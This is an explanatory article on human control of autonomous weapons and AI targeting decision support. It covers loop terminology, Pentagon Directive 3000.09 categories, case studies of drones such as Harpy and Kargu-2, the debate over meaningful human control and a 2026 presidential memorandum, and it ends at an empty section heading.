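# Human control of autonomous and nuclear weapons, and the limits placed on generative AI in targeting

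## What it means for a human to be in or on the loop

Human control of a weapon is the part people play in deciding what it attacks and when. Weapons that pick out their own targets have existed for decades, and armed forces now also use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift surveillance data, propose targets and draft plans. Officials, officers and campaigners nearly always describe the human role by picturing a decision as a loop and saying whether the person is in the loop, on the loop or out of it. These terms appear in American policy on nuclear weapons, in arguments about drones and, more recently, in discussions of generative AI, the software behind chatbots, which produces new text, images or code.

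The phrase "human in the loop" comes from control engineering. In 1965 M.J. Pedelty, reviewing artificial intelligence for NASA, divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without one. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces how officials later used the phrase to explain security policy. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks the Pentagon should stop using it. To understand why, readers first need to know what a decision to attack consists of.

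### From a truck on a road to a strike

Such a decision is part of what armed forces call the targeting cycle, which runs from finding and identifying a possible target to deciding, striking and assessing the result. For targets that turn up at short notice, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* (November 2021) lists six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Officers also call this sequence the kill chain.

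In a hypothetical case, a drone is circling over a road behind enemy lines when a covered truck pulls out from under some trees. People have already made several decisions by this point. A commander has set objectives and priorities. Planners and lawyers have worked out the rules of engagement, which define when troops may use force. Intelligence staff have sent the drone to this road because they expect rocket launchers there.

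An analyst finds the truck by noticing it on the video and flags it for a closer look. To fix it, analysts turn more sensors on it until they know what it is and exactly where it is. They first determine whether it is friendly, hostile or neutral, then what type of vehicle it is, and then, if they can, what it is about to do. They also estimate how long it will stay in the open. To track it, the crew keeps the camera on it. If it disappears into a tunnel, they have to fix it again and may even have to find it again.

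Most of the deliberation happens in the step that the Air Force calls "target". Staff check the truck against the no-strike list, the rules of engagement and the law of war. They estimate the harm to anyone nearby, choose a weapon and ask whoever holds the authority for approval. If a farmhouse stands thirty metres from the road, this is when someone suggests using a smaller bomb or waiting until the truck has moved on. In the engage step, they confirm that the truck is hostile and send the order to the weapon's operator, who has to receive and understand it before firing. Afterwards, someone looks at the wreck and says whether it needs a second strike.

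In practice, the steps overlap. If the drone that spots the truck is armed, its crew may find and fix the target almost at once and strike without a lengthy approval process. A commander can also delegate the authority to approve a strike to the headquarters or aircrew with the best view of events, while some sensitive targets need a decision from above the commander of the whole joint force. The human in the loop is therefore often several people who know different things.

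### What happens if the person does nothing

One question sorts out the three positions: what happens to the truck if the person responsible does nothing?

Suppose a weapon system has identified a truck as a target and the person overseeing it does nothing. With a human in the loop, the system cannot attack until a person approves that attack, so if the approving officer is called away or cannot decide, the truck drives off. With a human on the loop, the system fires on its own unless a supervising person stops it, so the attack goes ahead. With a human out of the loop, the person can't change what happens, even by trying to intervene. For example, a commander may have launched a weapon an hour ago to search the area for vehicles of a certain shape, and nobody can reach it now.

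Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, defines the three terms along these lines, and lawyers still cite its definitions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the terms to the official US weapon categories.

The difference between a human in the loop and a human on the loop matters most when operators are tired, distracted or overloaded. If the operator fails to act, a system with a human in the loop does not attack, whereas one with a human on the loop can go ahead. Some commanders still want to move to the second arrangement. In February 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then responsible for the air defence of North America, told senators that the military had to make this change so that it could decide "at the speed of relevance". The general added that some existing systems were even slower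 than those with a human in the loop, because in them the human *is* the loop.

Critics of the vocabulary object that whether a human is in the loop depends on where one draws the loop. An essay in the magazine Providence (November 2024) gives the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile in service since 1991. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, determines that it is hostile and releases the missile, which then flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar and calculates how to intercept the aircraft. The human is in the loop if it is drawn around the decision to fire, but not if it is drawn around the choice of course.

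Much of this ambiguity goes away if the decision in question is whether to attack a particular target. The AMRAAM has a human in the loop because it isn't launched unless the pilot acts. Broad orders are harder to classify. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed aircraft that would fly beside a crewed fighter while its pilot, in one official's phrase, calls plays. If the pilot orders them to clear the sky ahead and they select which aircraft to shoot, they will attack without further input from the pilot. The pilot is then on the loop if a recall would work and out of it if not, regardless of the original order.

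The other, more serious complaint is that the terms set no standard for the quality of the person's involvement. DiNapoli's example is the C-RAM, an Army gun that detects and shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. A former operator described the job as pressing a button to authorise the weapon to track and destroy the projectile, in a time near the limit of human reaction. Formally, that person approves each engagement. Human Rights Watch counts a weapon as fully autonomous, even with a human on the loop, if supervision is so limited that it makes no difference. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, likewise warn that having a human in or on the loop does not guarantee any particular quality of involvement.

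DiNapoli concludes that the Pentagon should drop the term "loop" altogether, which goes further than the complaint requires. It is useful to know whether an attack needs a person's approval or goes ahead unless a person objects, even though this doesn't show whether that person had the time and information to judge.

### Weapon autonomy and decision support

People often fail to distinguish how much a weapon does on its own from how much software shapes what a person decides.

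Suppose that in the truck example no analyst was watching the video. Software scanned it along with the feeds from forty other drones, picked out the truck, linked it to an intercepted phone call, ranked it third on the day's list and recommended a missile. An officer read the entry and pressed "approve". This officer is in the loop by the do-nothing test, but nearly everything the officer knew about the truck came from the screen.

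Software of this kind is a decision-support system, which sorts information or recommends actions and leaves the decision to a person. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, compare these systems with autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon operates in one phase of the targeting cycle, the execution of the mission. Decision support can be used much earlier, when staff draw up target lists, and also later, when they assess the damage.

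The two properties vary independently. Some experts class a landmine as an autonomous weapon because it goes off without anyone's approval, but it contains no AI and gives no advice. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) draws on press interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts to describe Lavender, an Israeli database. Lavender combines phone records, social media connections and changes of address into a risk score for each person. It flags the people with the highest scores for possible lethal action but does not fire any weapon.

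Mistakes also lead to harm differently with autonomous weapons and decision support. Suppose the truck is a harmless bakery van that the system reports as a target, which is a false positive. An autonomous weapon attacks the van unless something prevents it. With decision support, Blanchard and Bruun call the harm indirect, because a person has to accept the false report and then act on it. This is safer to the extent that the person would have caught the mistake.

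The same weapon can fall into different categories of human control depending on how its crew uses it at the time, so a list of its hardware isn't enough to classify it. In manual mode, the operator of a Patriot air defence battery decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected. In "auto-fire" mode, the battery engages without the operator.

Dorsey and Bo (2025) observe in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that public debate has concentrated on weapons and given comparatively little attention to decision support. This is odd given how widely the software has spread. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) report in *Beyond Targeting* that a US Army corps using one such system, Maven Smart System, did targeting work with 20 people in 2022 that had taken 2,000 in the Iraq war of 2003. AI may not account for the whole reduction, since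 the two cases are nineteen years apart, but a hundredth of the staff means far fewer people examining each target. Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command wrote in March 2026 that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". His assurance covers who approves a target, but not how much the software has already shaped the decision.

### Three kinds of software

"AI" covers programs that work, and fail, in quite different ways. Three kinds matter for targeting.

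The oldest kind of system runs on fixed rules that programmers write in advance. Nadibaidze and colleagues give the example of software that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The same input always produces the same output, and an engineer can read the rule and check it. Patriot and the Navy's Aegis system have used such rules since the 1980s to engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically when operators switch that function on. A fixed rule for monitoring a road might raise an alert whenever a vehicle crosses a certain line after dark, whether the vehicle is a rocket launcher or an ambulance.

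Developers train an image classifier on examples instead of giving it a written rule. They show it many pictures labelled "truck", "tank" or "bus", and a procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Given a new picture, the classifier returns a label and usually a score. The Pentagon's Project Maven began with this technique in April 2017 because the military had more drone video than its analysts could watch, over four million hours by 2019. Thousands of people helped label and prepare the training data.

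What a classifier can recognise depends on its training examples. The software in the South Korean Cheongeom anti-tank missile was trained on more than 800,000 frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this amounts to between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of film, depending on the frame rate, and doubt that it is enough. The comparison is a little unfair, as they partly concede, because well-chosen stills differ from one another far more than consecutive frames do. The range of situations the examples cover matters more than the number of examples. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes a system that looks for temporary command centres. If its training data poorly reflect local religious or cultural practice, it may mistake a peaceful gathering for enemy activity.

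Generative models are the newest kind. A large language model learns from an enormous body of text which words are likely to follow others, and can then write an answer to almost any request. An essay from the Hoover Institution cites the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who described earlier machine reasoning as automating what takes a person about a second. Language models seem to do much more, and vendors offer them to armed forces for drafting briefings and summarising intelligence. One American start-up has advertised a chatbot to help choose the munition for a target. Where a classifier might label an object on the road "truck, 87 per cent", a generative model can write a paragraph on what the truck is probably carrying and why it matters. That paragraph may contain a hallucination, a false statement that the model presents as fact.

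A single product can combine several kinds of system. MetaConstellation, a platform from the American company Palantir, combines image recognition, automatic reading of text, alerts triggered by rules the user sets, and a window for asking questions in plain English. A valid criticism of one part may not apply to another, so Wood and colleagues want people to name the system they mean instead of saying "AI".

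### Why keep people in, and why take them out

The case for human control begins with the need for human judgment. Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that telling a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter takes an understanding of intentions that a robot could not have. Defenders of autonomous weapons answer that machines do not kill out of fear or anger. Human Rights Watch replies that emotions also restrain people, because they are reluctant to harm someone they identify with.

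The law of war requires commanders to weigh military necessity against harm to civilians and to be able to give their reasons. Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed* describes a study that rejected two AI targeting methods because they could not explain their results. If an autonomous weapon does something that would be a crime if a person did it, Human Rights Watch finds no satisfactory defendant among the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer and the machine. The Pentagon says whoever authorises or uses the weapon remains responsible for its lawful use. This identifies a defendant, but it does not show that it would be fair to punish a commander for something the commander could not foresee.

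The last, practical reason is that a second look catches errors. Both this argument and the argument from judgment weaken if machines get better at reading a scene or if people turn out to be poor checkers. The argument from accountability would hold even if machines never made mistakes.

Speed is the first reason to let a weapon act without human approval, since a person can't deliberate fast enough to stop a mortar round in flight. Another is jamming, which the war in Ukraine has illustrated most vividly. A drone that needs an operator's approval is useless once the enemy cuts the radio link, so Ukrainian firms sell "last mile" modules that keep guiding the drone to its target after contact breaks. The operator is in the loop when choosing a target, such as a truck. After contact breaks, no human controls the drone, so nobody can call it off if the truck turns into a school yard in the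 final seconds.

The number of weapons also matters, because one operator can fly one drone by hand but not two hundred. Wood and colleagues expect that as combat speeds up, officers will start to see the human as the bottleneck. Finally, the US government argued in a 2018 white paper that automated identification, tracking and engagement can let weapons strike more accurately, with less risk to civilians. That may well be right, but it is mostly an argument for better sensors and guidance, which a weapon that waits for a person's approval can also have.

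Nuclear weapons change the balance of these considerations so much that governments and experts treat them separately. One warhead can destroy a city, nobody can call back a ballistic missile after launch, and a leader who receives warning of an attack may have only minutes to decide. Numbers and precision matter little in deciding whether to start a nuclear war. Speed does matter, but a leader with only minutes to respond also has little time to discover that a warning is false. The Pentagon's documents reflect the difference. The *Providence* essay, published in late 2024, found only one commitment to a human "in the loop" in all of the department's strategy and policy, and it concerned nuclear weapons.

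## How weapons are sorted by autonomy

The Pentagon sorts weapons by who selects the target. Its categories are set out in Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and whose current version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days. The Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December 2026, so the January 2023 definitions still apply.

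### Three definitions

The directive defines target selection as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. Navigation and steering don't count, so a hypersonic missile that adjusts its own course is not autonomous in this sense if a person chose its target.

A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and guide the weapon to its target. The operator only has to keep control over which targets or groups to engage.

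An autonomous weapon, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is designed to let operators "intervene and terminate engagements" before "unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon malfunctions. The 2023 version of these definitions changed the 2012 version's "human operator" to "operator", but it defines an operator as a person, so software can't fill the role.

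The Congressional Research Service equates semi-autonomous weapons with a human "in the loop," operator-supervised weapons with a human "on the loop," and autonomous weapons with a human "out of the loop." These pairings are a useful guide, but they are inexact in several places.

The American categories overlap, since an operator-supervised weapon is one kind of autonomous weapon, whereas "on the loop" and "out of the loop" are mutually exclusive. A weapon also counts as autonomous if it is able to work without an operator. A weapon whose crew can call it back over a working radio link can therefore be autonomous, but its crew is not out of the loop, because that would mean nobody could step in.

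With a human in the loop, a person approves each attack. A semi-autonomous weapon only needs a person to select the targets. An operator can select a formation of eight tanks once, and the weapons may then attack eight times, at moments the software sets. The directive also counts some homing missiles that find their target only after launch as semi-autonomous, provided the crew follows procedures that maximize the chance that only the chosen targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. The AMRAAM air-to-air missile works roughly this way. Such a missile may be unable to tell the chosen aircraft from another one nearby, so whether it counts as semi-autonomous depends on when and where people fire it.

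Being on the loop is a matter of degree too. A supervisor who can stop a weapon before the damage becomes unacceptable may still be too late to prevent the first attack.

The directive does not apply to mines, cyber weapons, or systems that are not weapons. The last group includes most decision-support software, no matter how much it influences the choice of target.

### Six weapons

The clearest example of an autonomous weapon is the Harpy, an Israeli drone that attacks radars and is more than thirty years old. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary by Gregory Allen for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes its autonomous mode. The drone circles over an area for up to nine hours, waiting for emissions that match an onboard library of enemy radars, then homes in on the source and attacks. People choose the area and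 fill the library, but the drone selects the radar. Because it can attack any radar of the listed types, which is a general class of target, the Harpy isn't semi-autonomous in this mode, and its manufacturer openly calls it an autonomous weapon. It needs no machine learning, since a fixed rule is enough to compare a signal with a list.

The remaining argument about the Harpy is over how much its autonomy matters. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for arms control talks in Geneva, discusses missiles and shells that sense programmed categories of target and guide themselves to them. It argues that when such a munition "selects" a target, people have not delegated a decision to it, because it is carrying out their intentions. That is a reasonable description of a shell that lands within a minute, but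 it is harder to accept for a drone that waits nine hours, since much can change on the ground in that time.

The Switchblade 600, made by the American company AeroVironment, is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it dives into a target and explodes. Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes how earlier versions worked. An operator flew the drone for most of its mission, selected the target and gave up control only for the final dive. If the connection failed after that, the drone could keep pursuing the target on its own. Because a person selected the target, these versions were clearly semi-autonomous. The description may not apply to later versions.

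Anduril, another American company, makes the Altius 600 and 700, drones that can recognise and track targets and coordinate their attacks as a swarm. Anduril has marketed them as having an "operator on the loop", which would make them operator-supervised autonomous weapons. But its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that once a drone has found a potential target, the operator has to make the final call to engage or abort. That would put the human in the loop, since the software proposes the target and a person selects it. If the operator did nothing, the drone would attack under the first description but not under the second.

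The most disputed case is the Kargu-2, a small attack drone made by the Turkish company STM. In 2021 a United Nations report described its use by Libyan government forces in the country's second civil war. The drones reportedly identified supply convoys and retreating fighters and attacked them without a data link to an operator, so some analysts suggested they were fully autonomous. STM disputes this and says a human operator is supposed to carry out the drone's precision strikes in full.

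The missing data link isn't enough to classify the Libyan strikes, because a Switchblade can also finish its attack without one after a person has selected the target. The classification depends on whether somebody had picked out those convoys before the drones lost contact, and the public evidence doesn't establish this either way.

Russia deployed a drone called the V2U in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence describes it as an autonomous loitering munition whose sensors and software let it operate where jamming has cut off radio control. It can reportedly use AI to find, select and attack a target without an operator. If so, it belongs with the Harpy among weapons that select their own targets, but its task is harder. The Harpy looks for a radar signal that civilian objects rarely give off, while the V2U must identify the objects around it. However, this description comes from Russia's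 enemy and covers only the drone's capabilities. It does not show that a V2U selected its own target in any particular strike.

In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine used small quadcopter drones to attack airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups by hand. Each drone's AI could also adjust course after losing the signal, identify and prioritise targets with the drone's camera, and detonate on impact. The drones are semi-autonomous because the directive allows software to rank targets within a discrete group that an operator has selected, and aircraft parked on one airfield are such a group. It is less clear how often a drone lost its signal and then chose between two aircraft by itself.

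### The mode and the orders

The Altius shows that technical ability alone can't settle a weapon's category. Under a literal reading of the definitions, it is autonomous because it *can* select and engage targets without an operator. If the chief executive's account is right, it is also semi-autonomous because its users *intend* it to engage only targets an operator has selected.

The Department of Defense classifies a weapon by the modes in which people intend to use it. If one of those modes is autonomous, the weapon counts as autonomous for approval, even if its crew will normally use another. Commanders must then use the weapon as it was approved, whether as autonomous or semi-autonomous. The same approach explains how a Patriot air defence battery can change category when its crew switches to automatic fire.

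A weapon's autonomy depends as much on its orders as on its settings. Suppose a crew has a drone that can recognise vehicles. If they show it one truck on the screen and tell it to attack, the crew has selected the target. If they tell it to attack any truck it finds in a certain valley before dark, the drone selects the target.

An army can therefore acquire autonomous weapons by changing a setting or an order on drones it already has. An outsider would also find it hard to tell from a drone's wreckage which mode it was in. Companies add to the confusion because, as Just Security notes, they tend to describe their products in whatever terms win contracts.

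Armed forces have had practical reasons to restrict these weapons. An autonomous drone may meet a situation its designers did not foresee, or an enemy may hack it. If engineers reduce those risks, commanders will have less reason to keep the restrictions, and semi-autonomous drones now in service could suddenly move into the autonomous category.

### When a target group scatters

The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends heavily on what counts as a "specific target group". The directive defines it as a discrete group of potential targets, such as "a particular formation of enemy tanks". A general class of target or a type, such as one model of tank, doesn't qualify.

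Just Security tests this definition with a hypothetical case in which aerial reconnaissance detects a formation of enemy tanks. Twenty minutes later, a brigade launches a swarm of drones against it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have broken formation to look for cover. May the drones search for the tanks one by one, and is the swarm still semi-autonomous if they do?

At launch, the swarm clearly meets the definition because an operator has selected a particular formation of tanks. Whether it still meets the definition on arrival depends on how the drones recognise the tanks.

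If another aircraft kept its camera on the formation throughout and passed each tank's position to the swarm, the drones would be attacking the same tanks that the operator selected. The definition requires a discrete group but doesn't require its members to stay close together, so the swarm could still count as semi-autonomous.

If nobody has tracked the tanks and the drones carry only an image classifier trained to recognise that model, the drones can't tell which tanks belonged to the formation. In effect, they are attacking any tank of that model in the area. Under the directive, a model of tank doesn't count as a specific target group, so the swarm has become an autonomous weapon even though nobody has altered it since launch.

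Limiting the area the drones may search helps if the area is small, but tanks that scatter at 30 kilometres an hour for ten minutes can be anywhere within a circle of nearly 80 square kilometres. An area that large could also contain tanks from another unit, or a crew that is trying to surrender.

The commander's best argument rests on the rule for homing missiles that find their target after launch. Those missiles can't recognise individual targets either, but they count as semi-autonomous because their crews use them in a way that makes only the chosen targets likely to be in view. If the brigade knew there were no other vehicles within fifty kilometres, it could claim the same for its swarm. The claim gets weaker as time passes and the search area grows. The directive gives no figure for how likely a mistake has to be before the claim fails.

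The Pentagon doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons, so whether the swarm may attack depends on what it has been approved for. A commander may let it search for and attack tanks by model only if it has been approved for use as an autonomous weapon in such conditions, not just as a semi-autonomous one. The attack must also comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement.

In either case, the directive requires weapons to complete an attack within a time and area that match what the commander and operator intended. If they can't, they must break it off or get further input from an operator. The United States paper of 2018 also treats an attack on an authorised target as possibly "unintended" if circumstances have changed significantly since the authorisation, for example because the two sides have agreed a ceasefire. The safest design would therefore have the swarm request a new decision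 from an operator when it finds that the formation has gone. Armies most want drones that can act alone when jamming is heavy, but in those conditions the swarm couldn't send the request and would have to give up the attack.

### Meaningful human control

Neither the loop terms nor the Pentagon's categories set a standard for the quality of human control, so campaigners proposed one. In 2013, Article 36, a British non-profit that promotes public scrutiny of weapons and helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, began arguing for "meaningful human control". Under this principle, humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) considered how governments could apply the idea when they review new weapons.

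Many governments accepted a similar idea but did not agree on the wording. Human Rights Watch (2018) told diplomats in Geneva that most states referred to "human control", while a few preferred "intervention" or "judgment". Some added "meaningful", "effective" or "appropriate" to make clear that the control should be real. Human Rights Watch considered "meaningful human control" the strongest wording, but nobody had defined it precisely enough for an engineer to build a weapon that met it.

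*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) builds on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with agoraphobia may see every reason to go out and help an injured stranger but still be unable to leave the house, so the reason has no effect on what they do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process by which its users act, and derive two conditions from this, called tracking and tracing.

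Tracking requires a weapon to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. For example, a commander might be unwilling to attack a building with children inside. The weapon tracks this reason if it would hold back when children are present and attack when they are absent. A good record in testing doesn't prove that the weapon would do this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that reliably distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, but did so by detecting the snow behind most of the wolves. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

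The Harpy passes this test only in part. If its library contains only signals unique to enemy radars, it will attack those radars and ignore other transmitters, as its users want. But if the enemy puts a radar on the roof of a hospital, most commanders would have a strong reason to call off the attack, and the drone would attack anyway because it senses only radio emissions. Its users can reduce this problem by sending it over empty desert. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this kind of solution, since people can also keep a machine under control by limiting the situations it encounters.

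Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the weapon to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for the results. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the army's responsibility, and officers who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No one in either group meets both requirements, so the weapon is not under meaningful human control.

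The strikes in Libya may have gone wrong in this way, if the Kargu-2 did select its own targets there. STM may have assumed that an operator would always make the decision, while the unit on the ground assumed that the drone could tell fighters from civilians. In that case nobody satisfied the tracing condition. If an officer instead knew that the drone might attack any truck on the road and launched it anyway, the condition was satisfied, although the attack may have been a war crime. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this consequence. They regard meaningful human control as necessary but not sufficient for a weapon to be morally acceptable.

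Their account also allows for weapons that attack with no operator watching. Some critics of autonomous weapons insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Others think that a commander who follows NATO's targeting procedures before launch has enough control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that people can exercise control from a distance and in advance, but they doubt that following procedures gives commanders the understanding that tracing requires. A commander would have to judge, among other things, how well the weapon can comply with the law in that place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software and whether staff could switch it off in time.

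The position paper of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) defines autonomous weapons in almost the same words as the Pentagon, as weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. It adds that a match between the weapon's surroundings and a generalised "target profile" triggers a strike, so the user can't determine in advance who or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when or where. The Harpy's target profile is its library of radar signals. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) had already proposed building definitions and rules around this concept, because it concerns the process that causes the worry and applies to weapons of any physical shape.

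The Red Cross and Pentagon definitions could differ on whether a drone in Operation Spiderweb was autonomous. A Ukrainian operator selected a group of aircraft, which is enough to make the drone semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. If the drone then lost its signal and used its camera to choose one bomber from the row, the operator would not have known which aircraft it would hit. The Red Cross definition makes no exception for target groups, so the drone would arguably have been autonomous for the last part of its flight. The distinction hardly matters here because every aircraft in the row was a target, but it would matter a great deal if an ambulance had been among them.

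The United States rejects "human control" as the standard and prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its paper argues that an operator might control every aspect of a weapon yet exercise little judgment, "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve the strikes the weapon recommends. It also argues that a machine can serve human intentions better by taking control away from a person. For example, a US Air Force system takes over an aircraft that is about to fly into the ground and hands it back to the pilot once the danger has passed. According to the paper, the right amount of human involvement varies between weapons and situations, and is lower for a gun that shoots down incoming missiles.

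The button example is a good argument against a standard of mere control, but supporters of *meaningful* control use almost the same one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote a description of someone who pushes a button by reflex when a light goes on, and who is therefore in the loop but lacks meaningful control. Both sides agree that a person's presence isn't enough, but they disagree about whether governments should set a minimum that applies to every weapon. The American standard has no minimum, and in 2016 US diplomats described its vagueness as deliberate. Supporters of meaningful human control haven't agreed on a minimum either, though many want a treaty that would set one.

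They also differ over responsibility. The United States requires only that the people who use a weapon remain responsible for it, while the tracing condition also requires that they were in a position to understand what the weapon would do.

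## What rules govern autonomous conventional weapons

The Pentagon's written policy, Directive 3000.09, requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". US policy does not require a human in the loop for every weapon, and the word "loop" does not appear in the directive. Many people believe there is such a requirement, and public assurances encourage the mistake. For example, Admiral Cooper's assurance that humans will always decide what to shoot goes further than the directive, but it describes how one command fights.

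People can exercise that judgment well before an attack. Suppose a commander studies a valley, concludes that only enemy vehicles are using it, and sends in drones to attack any truck they find over the next twenty minutes. The commander has made a judgment about the use of force, even though nobody approves each attack. The directive relies on tests and the approval of senior officials rather than setting a minimum for that judgment.

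### Testing and senior review

Suppose a company offers the US Army a drone that searches an area for trucks and attacks them without further input from an operator. The Department of Defense directive requires three officials to approve the drone before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Formal development begins when a programme moves from maturing the technology to engineering a product, so the company and the Army can do much early research without approval at this level.

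The three officials check the design on paper. The design must let commanders exercise judgment, keep attacks within the time and area the commanders intended, and take account of the risk to people and objects that are not targets. There must also be a preliminary legal review and a plan for testing.

The tests have to be realistic and assume an enemy who adapts. For the truck drone, that might mean an enemy who hangs nets over real trucks and builds plywood decoys. Testers also look for unintended behaviour and check that engineers can quickly reprogram the software with new data. Operators need a display that clearly shows which actions they have to perform and which the drone will perform itself. The Army has to certify that it has trained them to use the drone lawfully and with appropriate judgment.

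A second review takes place before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the research official. The reviewers now want results instead of the plans they accepted earlier, along with a completed legal review and a system for detecting when field conditions have changed enough to make the drone unreliable. Fielding means operational use, so exercises and experiments do not need this second approval.

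The approval covers only what the reviewers looked at. If the Army later wants the drone to target boats, or to work in towns instead of open country, it needs both reviews again. It also needs them if engineers change the software so that it "substantially" differs from the approved version. That word is open to interpretation with machine learning, because engineers may retrain a classifier many times without any single update looking substantial.

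The directive sets no figure for how often a weapon may attack the wrong thing. It calls for developers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission, which it says doesn't mean avoiding all risk by never firing. This is reasonable, since no army could meet a standard of zero mistakes. But it makes the quality of testing very important, and the trend in testing is poor. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut the proposed budget of its operational testing office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). That office sets the standards for realistic tests and approves the test plans of the largest programmes, so the Pentagon could end up doing much less testing without any change to the directive.

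### Exemptions and the waiver

Many weapons are exempt from the senior review. These include semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects. Operator-supervised weapons are also exempt when they defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships or aircraft against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle. This covers a Patriot battery in automatic mode. The same exemption applies to operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations. All exempt weapons still need testing, a legal review and approval through the ordinary purchasing process.

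Both defensive exemptions apply only to "materiel" targets, meaning equipment. A gun that automatically shoots down rockets aimed at a base can qualify. The directive doesn't forbid the Army from setting the same gun to shoot people who climb the fence, but that use would need the senior review.

The exemption for uncrewed vehicles doesn't require the attack to be sudden or massive, and it lets a weapon use force when nobody is aboard the vehicle it protects. The target must be materiel, but the Pentagon's dictionary counts ships, tanks and aircraft as materiel, so there may be people inside. An uncrewed patrol boat with a supervised automatic gun could therefore fire on a crewed speedboat without the senior officials having reviewed the gun. As navies buy more uncrewed boats, the exemption will cover more weapons.

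In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who take part in the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. The law of war and the general duties to test weapons and design them for human judgment still apply. But the directive sets no time limit on a waiver and no test of urgency, so in wartime the truck drone could reach troops without either review if the deputy secretary agreed.

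### The June 2026 memorandum

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum that ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by September 3. The White House also told the Pentagon to review the directive every year after that. Three months past the deadline, no text of an update is public, so nobody outside government can say what has changed, if anything. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex on the same timetable, so some of the new policy may stay secret.

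The memorandum requires all AI that national security agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It counts a system as controllable if people can monitor its operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". This test is weaker than requiring a human in the loop, and it may be weaker than requiring a human on the loop. If the operator of the truck drone can watch it and call off an attack, the drone is clearly controllable. But suppose jamming cuts the link and the unit only learns the next day that the drone attacked two buses. The unit can still monitor outcomes and take corrective action by grounding the other drones and retraining their software. On a loose reading, that might meet the test, even though the operator could not have stopped the attack.

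The memorandum mentions human oversight only once, in a complaint that rival countries neglect it. It instead emphasizes the chain of command. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for legal use, and the updated directive must respect their authority. An analysis published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, notes that the memorandum places accountability within the chain of command rather than with an outside regulator. The analysis also interprets the contractor clauses as largely a response to the Pentagon's legal battle with the AI company Anthropic.

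Those clauses deny any company the ability to disable, degrade or block an AI system that troops depend on, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies. An agency head may grant exceptions for up to a year and must report each exception to two presidential advisers within 30 days.

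There is a good argument for this. A supplier in a contract dispute shouldn't be able to switch off targeting software that a soldier under fire depends on, and voters can't remove a software company's board as they can a president. But it also removes one possible check on a weapon. A company that thought its classifier was unfit to pick out trucks in a crowded town could warn the Pentagon or decline the contract at the start, but it couldn't build in a block and keep control of it. That leaves only the government's own checks, which the government is rewriting.

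Just Security argued in July that the Pentagon should update the directive's definitions but keep their basic structure. Even a modest update, such as widening what counts as a "specific target group", could reclassify many autonomous weapons as semi-autonomous and so exempt them from the senior review.

### The defense bill in Congress

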